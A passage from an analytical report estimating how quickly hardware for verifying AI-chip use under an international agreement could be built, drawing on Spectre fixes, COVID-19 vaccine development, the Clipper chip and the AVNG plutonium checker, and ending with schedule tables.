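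These owners were protecting their own data, and AI developers might tolerate less of a slowdown for the benefit of foreign inspectors. Some of the patches reduced performance by more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would accept to satisfy regulations. A quick firmware version of a verification feature could have the same problem, so engineers should measure its effect on large training runs before governments make it compulsory.

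### The flaws kept coming

The fixes of 2018 and 2019 stopped particular flaws, but researchers kept finding related ones. In May 2019, six weeks after Cascade Lake went on sale, Intel and several research teams disclosed another group. Three years later, researchers found a way around newer hardware defences from both Intel and Arm. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Resurrect Spectre v2 Attack Against Intel CPUs* describes a later attack that worked on Intel's latest generation at the time.

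In 2025, the research group VUSec in Amsterdam found flaws that could affect systems with every known protection switched on. VUSec's *Training Solo* advised owners to install new firmware and operating-system updates. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that the barriers between cloud customers and the host machine were incomplete on five generations of AMD processors and on Intel's Coffee Lake, according to the abstract published by Semiconductor Engineering. They measured a negligible slowdown from the fix, as TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reported.

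More attacks followed in 2026. In August, two MIT researchers got past protections on Intel and AMD processors (Bada, 2026, *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*). AMD's bulletin listed four generations of its processors as affected, and Linux developers had already merged a fix, according to *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (凤凰网, 2026). The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, which is easy for someone who owns it or rents part of it.

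In September, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) described another flaw in processors from several companies. The chipmakers replied that their products already had the necessary controls and that software developers should use them. Linux developers and Oracle then changed their software. More than nine years after Horn's first report, chipmakers were still relying on software to contain this kind of flaw.

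This matters for AI chips because Nvidia's confidential computing depends on an Intel or AMD processor to isolate the customer's job. One version of Foreshadow broke into Intel's trusted execution environment and exposed the keys used to sign its attestations. If this happened under an international agreement, inspectors would have to replace the keys and decide which earlier reports they could still trust.

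They would also need a rule about updates, since a cheater might delay one that closed a hole it could exploit. A rule requiring the newest firmware would have forced owners in early January 2018 to install microcode that made some computers restart unexpectedly. Rollback protection would make the problem worse by preventing owners from returning to the previous version. A better rule might give owners a few weeks to test each update and let both governments approve an emergency return to an older one.

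A new open processor would not automatically avoid these flaws. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported that three commercial processors using the open RISC-V instruction set were vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre, and that defences built for older kinds of processor did not carry over directly. All three gain speed by running instructions before knowing whether they will be needed. A guarantee processor could avoid most of this risk by being slower and simpler, provided it could still keep up with the AI chip it was monitoring.

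### How far the comparison goes

The 52 days Intel took to finish the corrected microcode are probably the closest match to a crash program for firmware. That fits the forum post's estimate of one to two months for new firmware on AI chips. Intel's engineers already knew what they were trying to build, had at least a partial explanation of what had gone wrong, and were under intense public pressure. The first version took about seven months, but the agreed announcement date makes it hard to tell how much of that time the engineers needed. Nvidia would have fewer chip generations to cover than Intel did, but it would have to agree with governments on what the firmware should report.

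The microcode is a slightly better precedent than a pure repair would be, because it added new commands to processors already in use. Intel could add them only because the existing circuits could carry them out. A firmware meter for AI chips would also depend on counters that Nvidia had already built into the chips.

Competitors cooperated well enough to prepare fixes for most of the world's computers in secret. Krzanich, quoted by SecurityBrief UK, cited this as proof that rivals will work together when the need is great. But they left some people out. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained about how the companies had handled the disclosure, which All About Circuits interpreted as criticism of keeping Linux developers uninformed while others had months to prepare. A verification program would have less reason for secrecy, but it would involve asking firms to help restrict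 their own products, whereas in 2017 they all wanted the flaws fixed.

The silicon changes took 15 to 22 months, less than the forum post's estimate of over two years for a new feature on Nvidia's chips. Intel was changing circuits it understood well, in products already on its schedule, and it ran its own factories. Nvidia would need TSMC's help, and a new security block would need a specification, new firmware and a way for inspectors to use it. I think 15 months is close to the fastest plausible time for a small silicon change that happens to come at the right point in a product's development.

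Producing redesigned chips faster would not have helped much with the computers people already owned. Fortune reported that US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, at first suggested replacing affected processors, which industry experts called unfeasible. Intel at first promised firmware updates only for products from the previous five years, with older ones to follow according to customers' priorities. An agreement on AI could not leave out old chips in this way.

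### Could governments have forced a faster fix?

Intel might have produced silicon fixes sooner if governments had insisted, but most governments didn't know about the flaws in 2017. Senator John Thune said at a hearing in July 2018 that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the public announcement, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) lists the hearing's subjects as supply chain security and the handling of disclosures, so even then the speed of new silicon was not the main concern.

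Intel also had only a modest commercial reason to rush. Krzanich expected the flaws and their fixes to have a negligible effect on sales, and the software patches had already dealt with the most urgent danger. A government order could have changed Intel's priorities, for instance by making it redo the masks for the expensive desktop models it released without silicon fixes.

The gap between Intel's notebook and server chips suggests roughly how much time Intel could have saved. If the server chips had also taken 15 months, they would have arrived seven months earlier. Server customers need longer testing, so some of that gap was probably unavoidable, and saving a few months seems more realistic. Saving much more would have meant less checking, and Intel had just shown the risk of that with its microcode. A similar mistake in silicon would have required a respin.

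## What does rapid vaccine development show about speed?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 on December 11, 2020, eleven months after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome. Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. Developers saved much of that time by overlapping steps they normally take in sequence, and by making doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. A crash program for chips could copy both methods. But the vaccine developers used a technology that researchers had worked on for nearly thirty years, and their trials showed whether the vaccines worked more clearly than tests can show whether a chip is secure.

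### From genome to authorisation

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a protein on the surface of a virus. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To adapt the vaccine to a new virus, researchers mainly have to change the instructions.

The biotech firm Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) finalized the genetic sequence for their COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public. The first volunteer was injected 63 days after they finalized the sequence, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

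Vaccine trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 looks for side effects and signs of effectiveness in up to several hundred, and phase 3 enrolls thousands to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. Moderna began phase 2 in May, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership both began phase 3 on July 27.

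| Date in 2020 | Milestone | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Virus genome becomes public | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and NIH settle the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| May 15 | US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin phase 3 | 198 |
| November 20 | Pfizer applies for emergency authorisation | 314 |
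| December 11 | FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| December 18 | FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US defense and health departments, aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It began two months after Moderna's first trial injection, so it mainly helped by paying for large trials and early production. Officials considered more than 70 possible vaccines and backed six, two from each of three platforms (technologies that can deliver vaccines against different diseases). Two of the platforms, including mRNA, had never produced a licensed vaccine, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

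Pfizer took no federal money for development. The government promised to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after authorisation and as the doses arrived. Moderna, a much smaller company, received $430 million for trials and other development work, then payments for reaching production milestones. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that Moderna's price was $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus if the FDA authorised the vaccine by January 31, 2021.

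### What the companies compressed

Companies normally pause between trial phases to study the results and decide whether the next phase is worth its cost. One company told GAO that it might usually spend six months reviewing phase 2 data, but spent three weeks on that review for its COVID-19 vaccine. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1.

At least half the companies also began human trials before completing certain animal studies. One skipped new animal toxicology studies because it already had results from more than ten such studies on the same platform. To save time, another didn't search for the lowest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. Chip designers could similarly save time by using a larger or slower security block that they already understand, then improving it in the next version.

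*International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that vaccine makers usually wait for proof that a product works before they expand production. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government took on much of the risk that doses made early would prove unusable. By January 2021, five of the program's six vaccine companies had begun commercial-scale manufacturing, although the FDA had authorised only two vaccines. The Army Corps of Engineers was overseeing work to expand the factories.

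### What still took time

Phase 3 couldn't end until enough volunteers had caught COVID-19. Pfizer's trial enrolled 43,548 people and gave about half of them a placebo. The main analysis included 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Since the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Moderna's trial of 30,420 people had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 94%.

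Enrolling more volunteers shortened the wait for enough cases to test the vaccines. People in Moderna's placebo group fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 a year. At that rate, 15,210 people would produce 185 cases in about 11 weeks, while half as many people would need 22 weeks. The surge in infections in late 2020 also shortened the wait. According to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, three researchers had proposed in March 2020 to replace phase 3 with a trial that deliberately infected volunteers, which they thought could save months. Moderna and Pfizer ran ordinary trials instead.

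Extra volunteers couldn't shorten the safety follow-up. The FDA based its decisions on a median of two months of observation after the second dose, given three or four weeks after the first. Full approval typically requires at least six months of follow-up, but most adverse events appear within about six weeks of vaccination. Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief adviser, said in Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* that his team had identified "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". Similarly, testing more chips wouldn't shorten a 1,000-hour reliability test.

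### Late vaccines and missing doses

The FDA authorised a third vaccine from the program, made by Janssen, in February 2021. By late March, AstraZeneca and Novavax had not yet applied for US authorisation, and Sanofi had not started phase 3. Their initial production contracts were worth $4.6 billion, more than half the $8.75 billion total for all six companies, and served as insurance in case the other vaccines failed.

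A promising platform didn't guarantee success. CureVac, a German company outside the program, also made an mRNA vaccine, but *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* gives its efficacy as 48.2%, below the 50% minimum the FDA wanted.

Production was also slower than promised. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, and 226 million by March 29. Because production started early, some doses were ready when the FDA made its decision, but manufacturers still needed months to reach high volume, even with priority ratings on their supplies.

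### The same methods for chips

The table applies the vaccine program's methods to a chip program. The costs are based on figures for chip design and production and on illustrative prices of $20,000 for an advanced wafer and $500 for a guarantee processor with its enclosure.

| Vaccine program | Chip program | Rough cost | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six vaccines on three platforms | Several approaches, such as sealed enclosures and modified network cards | Over $400 million per leading-edge chip design; much less for an enclosure | Up to two years if the first approach fails |
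| Doses made before trial results | Production wafers started at tape-out | $40 million for 100,000 processors, before packaging and memory | About five months if the design works |
| Factories expanded during trials | Packaging machines ordered during design | The machines' price, less what other customers pay to use them | At least seven to nine months if packaging is the limit |
| Promises to buy doses | A promise to buy 100,000 guarantee processors | $50 million, due on delivery | Part of the year that firms might wait for clear demand |
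| Data reviews cut from six months to three weeks | A standing panel that rules on test results within weeks | Mostly staff time | Possibly months at each decision |

The five-month saving from early production assumes that engineers test the first samples for three months. If the factory gives the samples top priority, those tests end about 172 days after tape-out. Production wafers started then would take another 138 to 162 days to become packaged chips. If the factory had started them at tape-out, the chips would be ready before the tests ended. The program wouldn't need extra masks, because the samples and production wafers use the same set.

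Early production is a bad bet for a first version. If only 5% of designs work the first time, as Siemens' survey suggests, it would save about a week on average and almost always waste the $40 million. If a corrected second version had a 70% chance of working, early production would save three and a half months on average, for an expected loss of $12 million. The program should therefore save most of its early production for the second version. It could also start some first-version wafers but stop before the metal layers, so the factory could still use them if the correction changed only the wiring.

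Packaging capacity is a safer purchase because TSMC could use the machines for other AI chips if the new chip failed. Memory already attached to a faulty processor couldn't be reused that way, so the program might leave finished wafers unpackaged until the tests end. It would then save about six weeks less.

*Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* describes purchase promises as among the vaccine program's most central features because they showed companies there would be demand. The contracts with Pfizer and Moderna suggest two approaches for chips. A promise to buy might be enough for Nvidia, which can pay its own engineers, while a startup making enclosures would need money at each milestone. A speed bonus proportional to Moderna's would add about $122 to the price of a $500 guarantee processor, or about $12 million for 100,000 processors.

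Five of the six companies also agreed that if they stopped production for business reasons or went bankrupt, they would license their formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could supply the government. A chip program should ask for the same right from any startup whose enclosure it depends on. Transferring the know-how would still take time, so the clause is only a fallback.

### What would count as success?

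Pfizer's contract depended on FDA authorization. The agency had published in advance that a vaccine had to show at least 50% efficacy, with the lower end of the statistical range above 30%. Pfizer's range was 90% to 98%, so its vaccine clearly met the standard.

Security testing has no comparable measure. If hired attackers find 20 flaws, engineers can fix them but don't know how many remain. Having two teams search independently gives a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five would remain. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low, and a national laboratory may find the hard ones they missed.

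A contract could instead require a chip to survive a fixed test, such as three months of attacks by three teams with $10 million each. That would give companies a target and let the government pay on time. The test would show roughly what an attack costs, but not that the chip is secure. For an agreement with China, both governments would also have to accept the test.

Vaccine trials had a similar weakness with rare side effects. Pfizer's trial had about an 83% chance of detecting an adverse event that affects one person in 10,000, but could easily miss rarer ones. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. Doctors could report those cases because patients came to them for help. A state that had broken a verification chip would try to hide the break, so monitoring after release would catch much less. A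 chip program therefore has less reason to shorten its security tests than vaccine makers had to shorten their safety follow-up.

### Is there an mRNA platform for chips?

Covid-19 vaccine developers could move quickly in 2020 because earlier researchers had already solved the problems that take a long time. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces this earlier work. Researchers tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, researchers made mRNA that didn't provoke a strong inflammatory reaction. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, for rabies, began in 2013. Researchers also needed fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells. In 2016, they worked out the shape of a coronavirus's spike protein before it fuses with a cell, which helped them design the right target for the new vaccines.

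Existing roots of trust could speed up development of a location check or a simple operating licence, much as the mRNA platform sped up vaccine development, because engineers would mainly have to change the firmware. This applies at least among parties that trust Nvidia.

No such platform exists for an AI chip that can resist a hostile state with no inspectors present, because both the enclosure and the method of checking a finished chip against its design are still unproven. This technology is closer to where vaccine technology was in 1993 than in 2020. An emergency budget could pay for many experiments, but nobody could predict when one would succeed.

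A platform for chips might consist of one open guarantee processor and one type of enclosure that work with accelerators from several companies. Engineers would then change only the connections for each new chip, and both governments could reuse some of their earlier test results. Designing for reuse would also avoid a weakness of the vaccine program, which *Maintaining Warp Speed* faulted for being reactive and specific to COVID-19.

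This early research can be cheap compared with emergency spending. Lalani and colleagues count $31.9 billion in US public spending on the mRNA vaccines through March 2022. About 92% of that went to buying doses, and about 1%, or $337 million, went to directly related work before the pandemic. Known grants for FlexHEG total at most about 4% of that $337 million.

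## Why might past crash programs make verification hardware look faster than it is?

The wartime fuze and radar and the COVID-19 vaccines probably make verification hardware look faster to build than it is. They are among the crash programs that succeeded, and none needed an opponent's trust. Two less famous projects are more like verification hardware: a US government chip for tapping encrypted phone calls and a machine for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons. Engineers built both, but neither came into wide use.

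### The programs people remember are the ones that worked

Germany also worked on proximity fuzes during the Second World War, but it studied dozens of designs and fielded none. In April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, regulators had not licensed one. Lists of precedents for crash programs rarely include these cases, though they are as relevant as the American fuze or Moderna's vaccine.

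Leaving out the failures makes development look quicker even if every date is correct. Suppose a device takes from two to ten years to develop, with every duration equally likely. The average is six years. If a war ends five years after work begins, historians will mostly write about the devices that were ready in time, which took three and a half years on average. A planner who relied on those histories would underestimate the average by two and a half years, and might not realise that over 60% of the projects missed the war.

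People make a similar mistake, known as the planning fallacy, when they plan their own projects. Daniel Kahneman, who helped name it, once asked his teammates how long they would need to finish a school curriculum. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of the similar teams he knew of had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years. The many late projects in Siemens' surveys suggest that chip designers are often too optimistic as well.

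This bias affects comparisons between whole programs much more than it affects a schedule built from separate steps. TSMC's production times, for example, cover wafers for chips that failed as well as chips that sold.

### The opponent may own the chip

A security chip faces attackers who keep improving, whereas a type of glass tube that survives being fired from a gun today will still survive it next year. The coronavirus also changed after the vaccines came out, but it did so by random mutation, while a laboratory attacking a chip can learn from each failure.

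Attackers currently seem to have the advantage. Petrie and Aarne think that hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does, and that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures. They find it hard to estimate what this would cost per device, which matters a lot because a large secret training run needs thousands of chips.

The difficulty also depends on who owns the chip. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for mistakes in firmware, which existing protections can deal with if engineers use them properly. A well-funded group in a permissive country could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, using commercially available equipment. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it.

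The problem is therefore much worse for a treaty than for domestic rules. If an American company opens its chips, the government can search the building and prosecute the managers, but nobody can do that to a government that opens its own chips. That government also decides who enters the data center and repairs the machines, so Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that stop people from passing off tampering as repairs.

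### Both sides have to trust the design

Unlike the fuze, a verification chip can't rely on secrecy, and even publishing its design may not win the other side's trust. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a planted weakness could be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure, because the science of enclosures is less developed than cryptography.

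One remedy they propose is for both sides to design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. This would make it hard to hide a weakness, but it would also take time. Wartime engineers, such as those who developed Section T's fuze, didn't need that time because they didn't have to explain their designs to the enemy.

Aarne and Petrie also describe ways to avoid having to agree on a single enclosure. Each side could build its own, with one inside the other. Or each could build the enclosures for the other side's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. These arrangements would avoid some disagreement but require more engineering, since two nested enclosures would have to let out an AI chip's heat without leaving a way in.

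Both sides would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each side on site and detailed tests of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. The tests would reveal cheating only if the sample included an altered device and the inspectors recognised it. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%. With 2,900 altered devices, enough for a hundred-day training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would be about 95%.

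### One flaw can defeat every copy

Breaking into chips one at a time is slow. If a laboratory needs a week to open an enclosure without leaving a mark, one team would take 56 years to open 2,900 of them, and a hundred teams almost seven months. But attackers need to find a mistake in the chip's logic or firmware only once, as Spectre showed for ordinary processors. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would alter thousands of chips individually, and worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacture, because it would affect the whole production run.

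Designers can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, so that a thief who steals one key can imitate only that chip. They can also use two designs from separate teams, which are less likely to contain the same mistake, though each design needs its own checks. Neither measure protects everything, because a thief might be able to steal a powerful AI model by breaking into a single device, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

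Shared flaws also make it riskier to start production early. A batch of fuzes was still useful if half of them worked, but a chip design with a 50% chance of a fatal flaw could leave a program with no secure chips.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. US officials worried that criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it. The White House announced the scheme, including the Clipper chip, on April 16, 1993. It described the scheme as a voluntary program to improve privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement, according to a report by the computing society ACM (1994).

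Two phones with Clipper chips agreed on a temporary key for each call. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only after the sending chip transmitted a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key unique to the sending chip. Two government agencies each held a share of the unique key. Police who recorded a call could combine the shares, decrypt the copy and listen.

Critics asked why criminals would use a system that the government had promised to tap, and why anyone should trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. Officials let five outside cryptographers study the cipher, and in July 1993 the cryptographers reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. The government adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although the public comments were overwhelmingly critical.

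The flaw was in a different part of the system. The NSA had given samples of a related device to Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and had agreed to let him publish what he found. In April 1994, Blaze wrote a paper showing that users could get around the wiretapping feature. The receiving chip recognised a genuine copy of the key by a check number with only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try fakes until the chip accepted one. The user would then have strong encryption, and the government would have a useless copy of the key.

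NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic design objective. But AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, even though the government had agreed to buy a significant number of the phones, which cost over $1,000 each. *Remember the Clipper chip?* says the chip lasted only from 1993 to 1996. By the end of the decade, the government had also given up on similar schemes and relaxed its export rules for encryption.

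Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw. People could encrypt their messages in software for almost nothing, and a central store of keys would have attracted thieves. A treaty could avoid the first problem by making verification features compulsory. But the owner of an AI chip under a treaty, like the owner of a Clipper chip, might gain from defeating the features built into it.

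The cryptographers had examined the cipher, but the flaw Blaze found was in the small part of the system that enforced the rule. He found it using only the device's standard interface, without opening the chip or learning the secret cipher. Letting outsiders attack the whole system before it became a standard would have delayed the announcement, perhaps by months, but the designers could probably have fixed the flaw with a longer check number.

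### Thirteen years to build a plutonium checker

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that American treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to monitor because they are fairly large. Warheads are much harder to check because a measurement that shows a warhead is real may also reveal how it works.

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to work on this problem. The two countries would have placed spare weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. *The Trilateral Initiative*, an account by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of checking that the participants considered. They chose to accept secret weapon parts without trying to prove that the parts came from warheads, because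 proving it would have put more secrets at risk.

The experts settled on three questions about a sealed container: whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the AVNG, the machine they designed to answer these questions. Detectors inside measured the plutonium's gamma rays and neutrons in detail, but inspectors outside saw only a green light for yes or a red light for no. The machine shut down if anyone opened it in secure mode.

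Inspectors also needed a reason to trust the lights. If the IAEA supplied the machine, the host country would want to examine it first, which could take up to 18 months, and the IAEA would then have to make sure nobody had altered it. If the host supplied it, the light might turn green whatever was inside. One proposal was for the countries to build several copies, so the IAEA could take one to study and put the others under seal.

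*Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) noted that the parties still had no legal commitment after five years of work. By that November they had nearly agreed on a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended in 2002. The experts' final report said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the monitoring. Mayhew is less positive, and lists equipment checks, costs and the conditions for ending IAEA monitoring among the unresolved questions. Both accounts can be true, because the measurements could work before anyone had agreed on how to confirm that the measuring equipment could be trusted.

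American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA. The United States paid for the AVNG, and the Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF built it (Smith and Macarthur 2019, *AVNG*). The partners demonstrated it in the Russian city of Sarov in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium at a time (*AVNG system demonstration*). That was almost thirteen years after the Trilateral Initiative began, and the IAEA would still have had to do its own checks before using the machine.

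A crash program could have built AVNG much faster, so its thirteen years are not a forecast for AI chips. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, calls the timeframe "much too long" and blames some of the delay on staff turnover, budgets and policymakers. In the early stages, the experts spoke every month but met in person only twice a year. If ten decisions each had to wait for an in-person meeting, they would take five years at that pace, or ten weeks if the experts met weekly.

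Luke also concludes that adversaries can design such equipment together if their engineers talk freely and the problem is narrow. The AVNG had to make three fixed checks, whereas FlexHEG is meant to check compliance with new rules as governments agree on them, which makes it harder for two suspicious governments to approve. A crash program would do better to start by verifying one or two claims, such as the total amount of computation, and add others later.

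The partners found ways to test a machine whose detailed readings they could not see. *AVNG authentication features* lists measuring unclassified items with more of the data displayed, and choosing the order of measurements at random. Inspectors could test an AI chip in a similar way by running training jobs of known size at times the owner could not predict and checking the totals the chip reported.

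Governments are still working on warhead verification. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (April 2026), from the Vienna disarmament center VCDNP, describes a workshop exercise on how to verify warheads without endangering classified information.

### Would a lower standard be enough?

Tamper-proof hardware may be an unnecessarily high standard. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* calls the quest for absolute confirmation that a warhead is real "a fool's errand" and argues that inspectors must accept some uncertainty. Ansari and CNAS reason similarly about AI chips and think tamper-evident hardware could be enough where inspectors can visit.

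Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers could be ready to deploy in one to three years. Full tamper-proofing would take four to eight years on one reading of the CNAS report, so requiring only tamper evidence would save roughly three to five years. Engineers could adapt seals and cameras from nuclear inspections. Some Cold War seals turned out to be beatable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to beat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's chips without anyone noticing.

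Random checks would help inspectors find large-scale cheating. The Trilateral Initiative informally assumed that a country's sudden withdrawal of about 1% of the monitored material could be strategically important. For a country with a million AI chips in separate enclosures, 1% is 10,000. If the country had opened that many, inspectors who checked 300 enclosures at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one opened enclosure. If it had opened only 2,900, they would need to check about 1,030 for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors know about all the chips and always recognise tampering. Inspectors would also have to visit often, because a hundred-day training run could start and finish between annual visits.

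The main risk is that inspectors lose access to the chips. A government that expelled them could open its tamper-evident chips and keep using them, and other countries might not be able to respond in time.

Governments could also rely on other kinds of checking while the hardware is weak. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence gathering could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. A first agreement that relied on these methods would not have to wait for new hardware. But nobody knows how well the methods would work in a state that punishes people for talking.

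Combining several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret training run. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. If any deception that fooled one also fooled the other two, the chance would still be 50%. Baker and colleagues consider their six methods largely independent, but a small, loyal staff could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programs.

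A crash program could also release weak features first and strengthen them later. CNAS suggests starting with firmware, then adding tamper evidence and inspections, and working toward tamper-proofing in later generations of chips. Aarne and Petrie also expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard". If new firmware took one or two months, the most optimistic forum estimate, some protection could arrive about two years before new silicon. The strongest version would not arrive much sooner, though both inspectors and attackers would gain practice in the meantime. Governments might also rely on the weak version for longer than planned.

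Strengthening chips after release requires controlling their updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip should accept new firmware only if enough of the governments involved have signed it, for example three out of five. Each operating licence would also state the oldest firmware version the chip could run. If licences lasted three months, an owner could keep using a flawed version for up to three months after a fix came out. Shorter licences would shorten that period but create more work for operators.

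Firmware cannot add a protective enclosure, however, so chips installed during the weak stage would later need a retrofit or heavier inspections.

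## How long would a full crash schedule take, from decision to wide use?

If a crash program began in January 2027 and met about the usual amount of trouble, new firmware could be running on existing AI chips by June 2027. The first AI chips with a new security block would go on sale in late 2029, and chips with one would supply 90% of the world's AI computing power in about 2032. New silicon that could withstand attacks by a hostile state would arrive around mid-2031, if engineers can build it at all.

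These dates come from adding up the time for each step. The clock starts when officials have made the decision and chip firms have assigned engineers, and stops when the first firmware or production chips reach customers. The floor assumes that every step takes the shortest time anyone has good reason to expect and that nothing fails. The central case uses more likely times and adds the average delay from a failure. The slow case assumes longer steps and at least one failure.

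### Four paths to first use

Each cell gives the floor, central and slow cases in months.

| Step | Firmware only | Metal-layer change to a current chip | New block in a design not yet taped out | New silicon with strong tamper protection | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree what the feature must prove | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 6 | Setting up emulators; research on enclosures |
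| Design and check | 1 / 2 / 7 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 6 / 9 / 18 | 18 / 36 / 60 | Firmware, test plans, memory orders |
| Make samples | None | 1.8 / 1.8 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.7 / 2.7 | Production wafers |
| Test samples | None | 2 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 12 | Reliability tests, attacks, inspectors' training |
| Correct a failure | 0 / 0.9 / 1.7 | 0 / 1.1 / 3.8 | 0 / 4.8 / 10 | 0 / 4.8 / 10 | Practice on the flawed version |
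| Install firmware or wait for production chips | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 3.2 | 0 / 1.5 / 5 | 0 / 1.5 / 5 | Preparing pilot sites |
| Total, rounded | 2 / 5 / 15 | 7 / 14 / 27 | 13 / 24 / 48 | 25 / 54 / 96 | |

For firmware, the design estimates of one and two months come from the 2026 forum post, and the seven-month figure comes from Intel's first Spectre patches. Intel then took 52 days, or 1.7 months, to replace its faulty microcode. The central case assumes an even chance of a similar mistake.

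For a metal-layer change, the factory could start from wafers that already have their transistors. If wiring accounts for half of an illustrative 80 layers, top-priority wafers would need 28 more days instead of 56, and masks and packaging would bring the total to 54 days. The seven-month floor is too short to plan on, since Intel's quickest silicon fix took 15 months, much closer to the central case of 14 months.

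The six months for a new block is the time twenty engineers would need to do ten person-years of work, the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate. The nine months is the time OpenAI took to design Jalapeño. Samples take 82 days at top priority. In the floor case, the factory starts production wafers at tape-out, which saves about five months. In the central case, the factory starts them at tape-out only for the corrected version. If that version has a 70% chance of working, the average wait is 1.5 months.

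With strong tamper protection, the chip can be designed in the time it takes to develop the enclosure. The 18-month figure is the low end of the CNAS range, and the 36-month figure comes from Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed program, which would end with a prototype. These are the weakest numbers in the table, and the work could take longer than even the slow case.

The other inputs are assumptions. They include all the times for reaching agreement and installing firmware, the design time for a metal-layer change, and the longer design and testing times in the slow cases. The time for reaching agreement could easily be the least accurate of these if China takes part, since the machine for checking plutonium took almost thirteen years.

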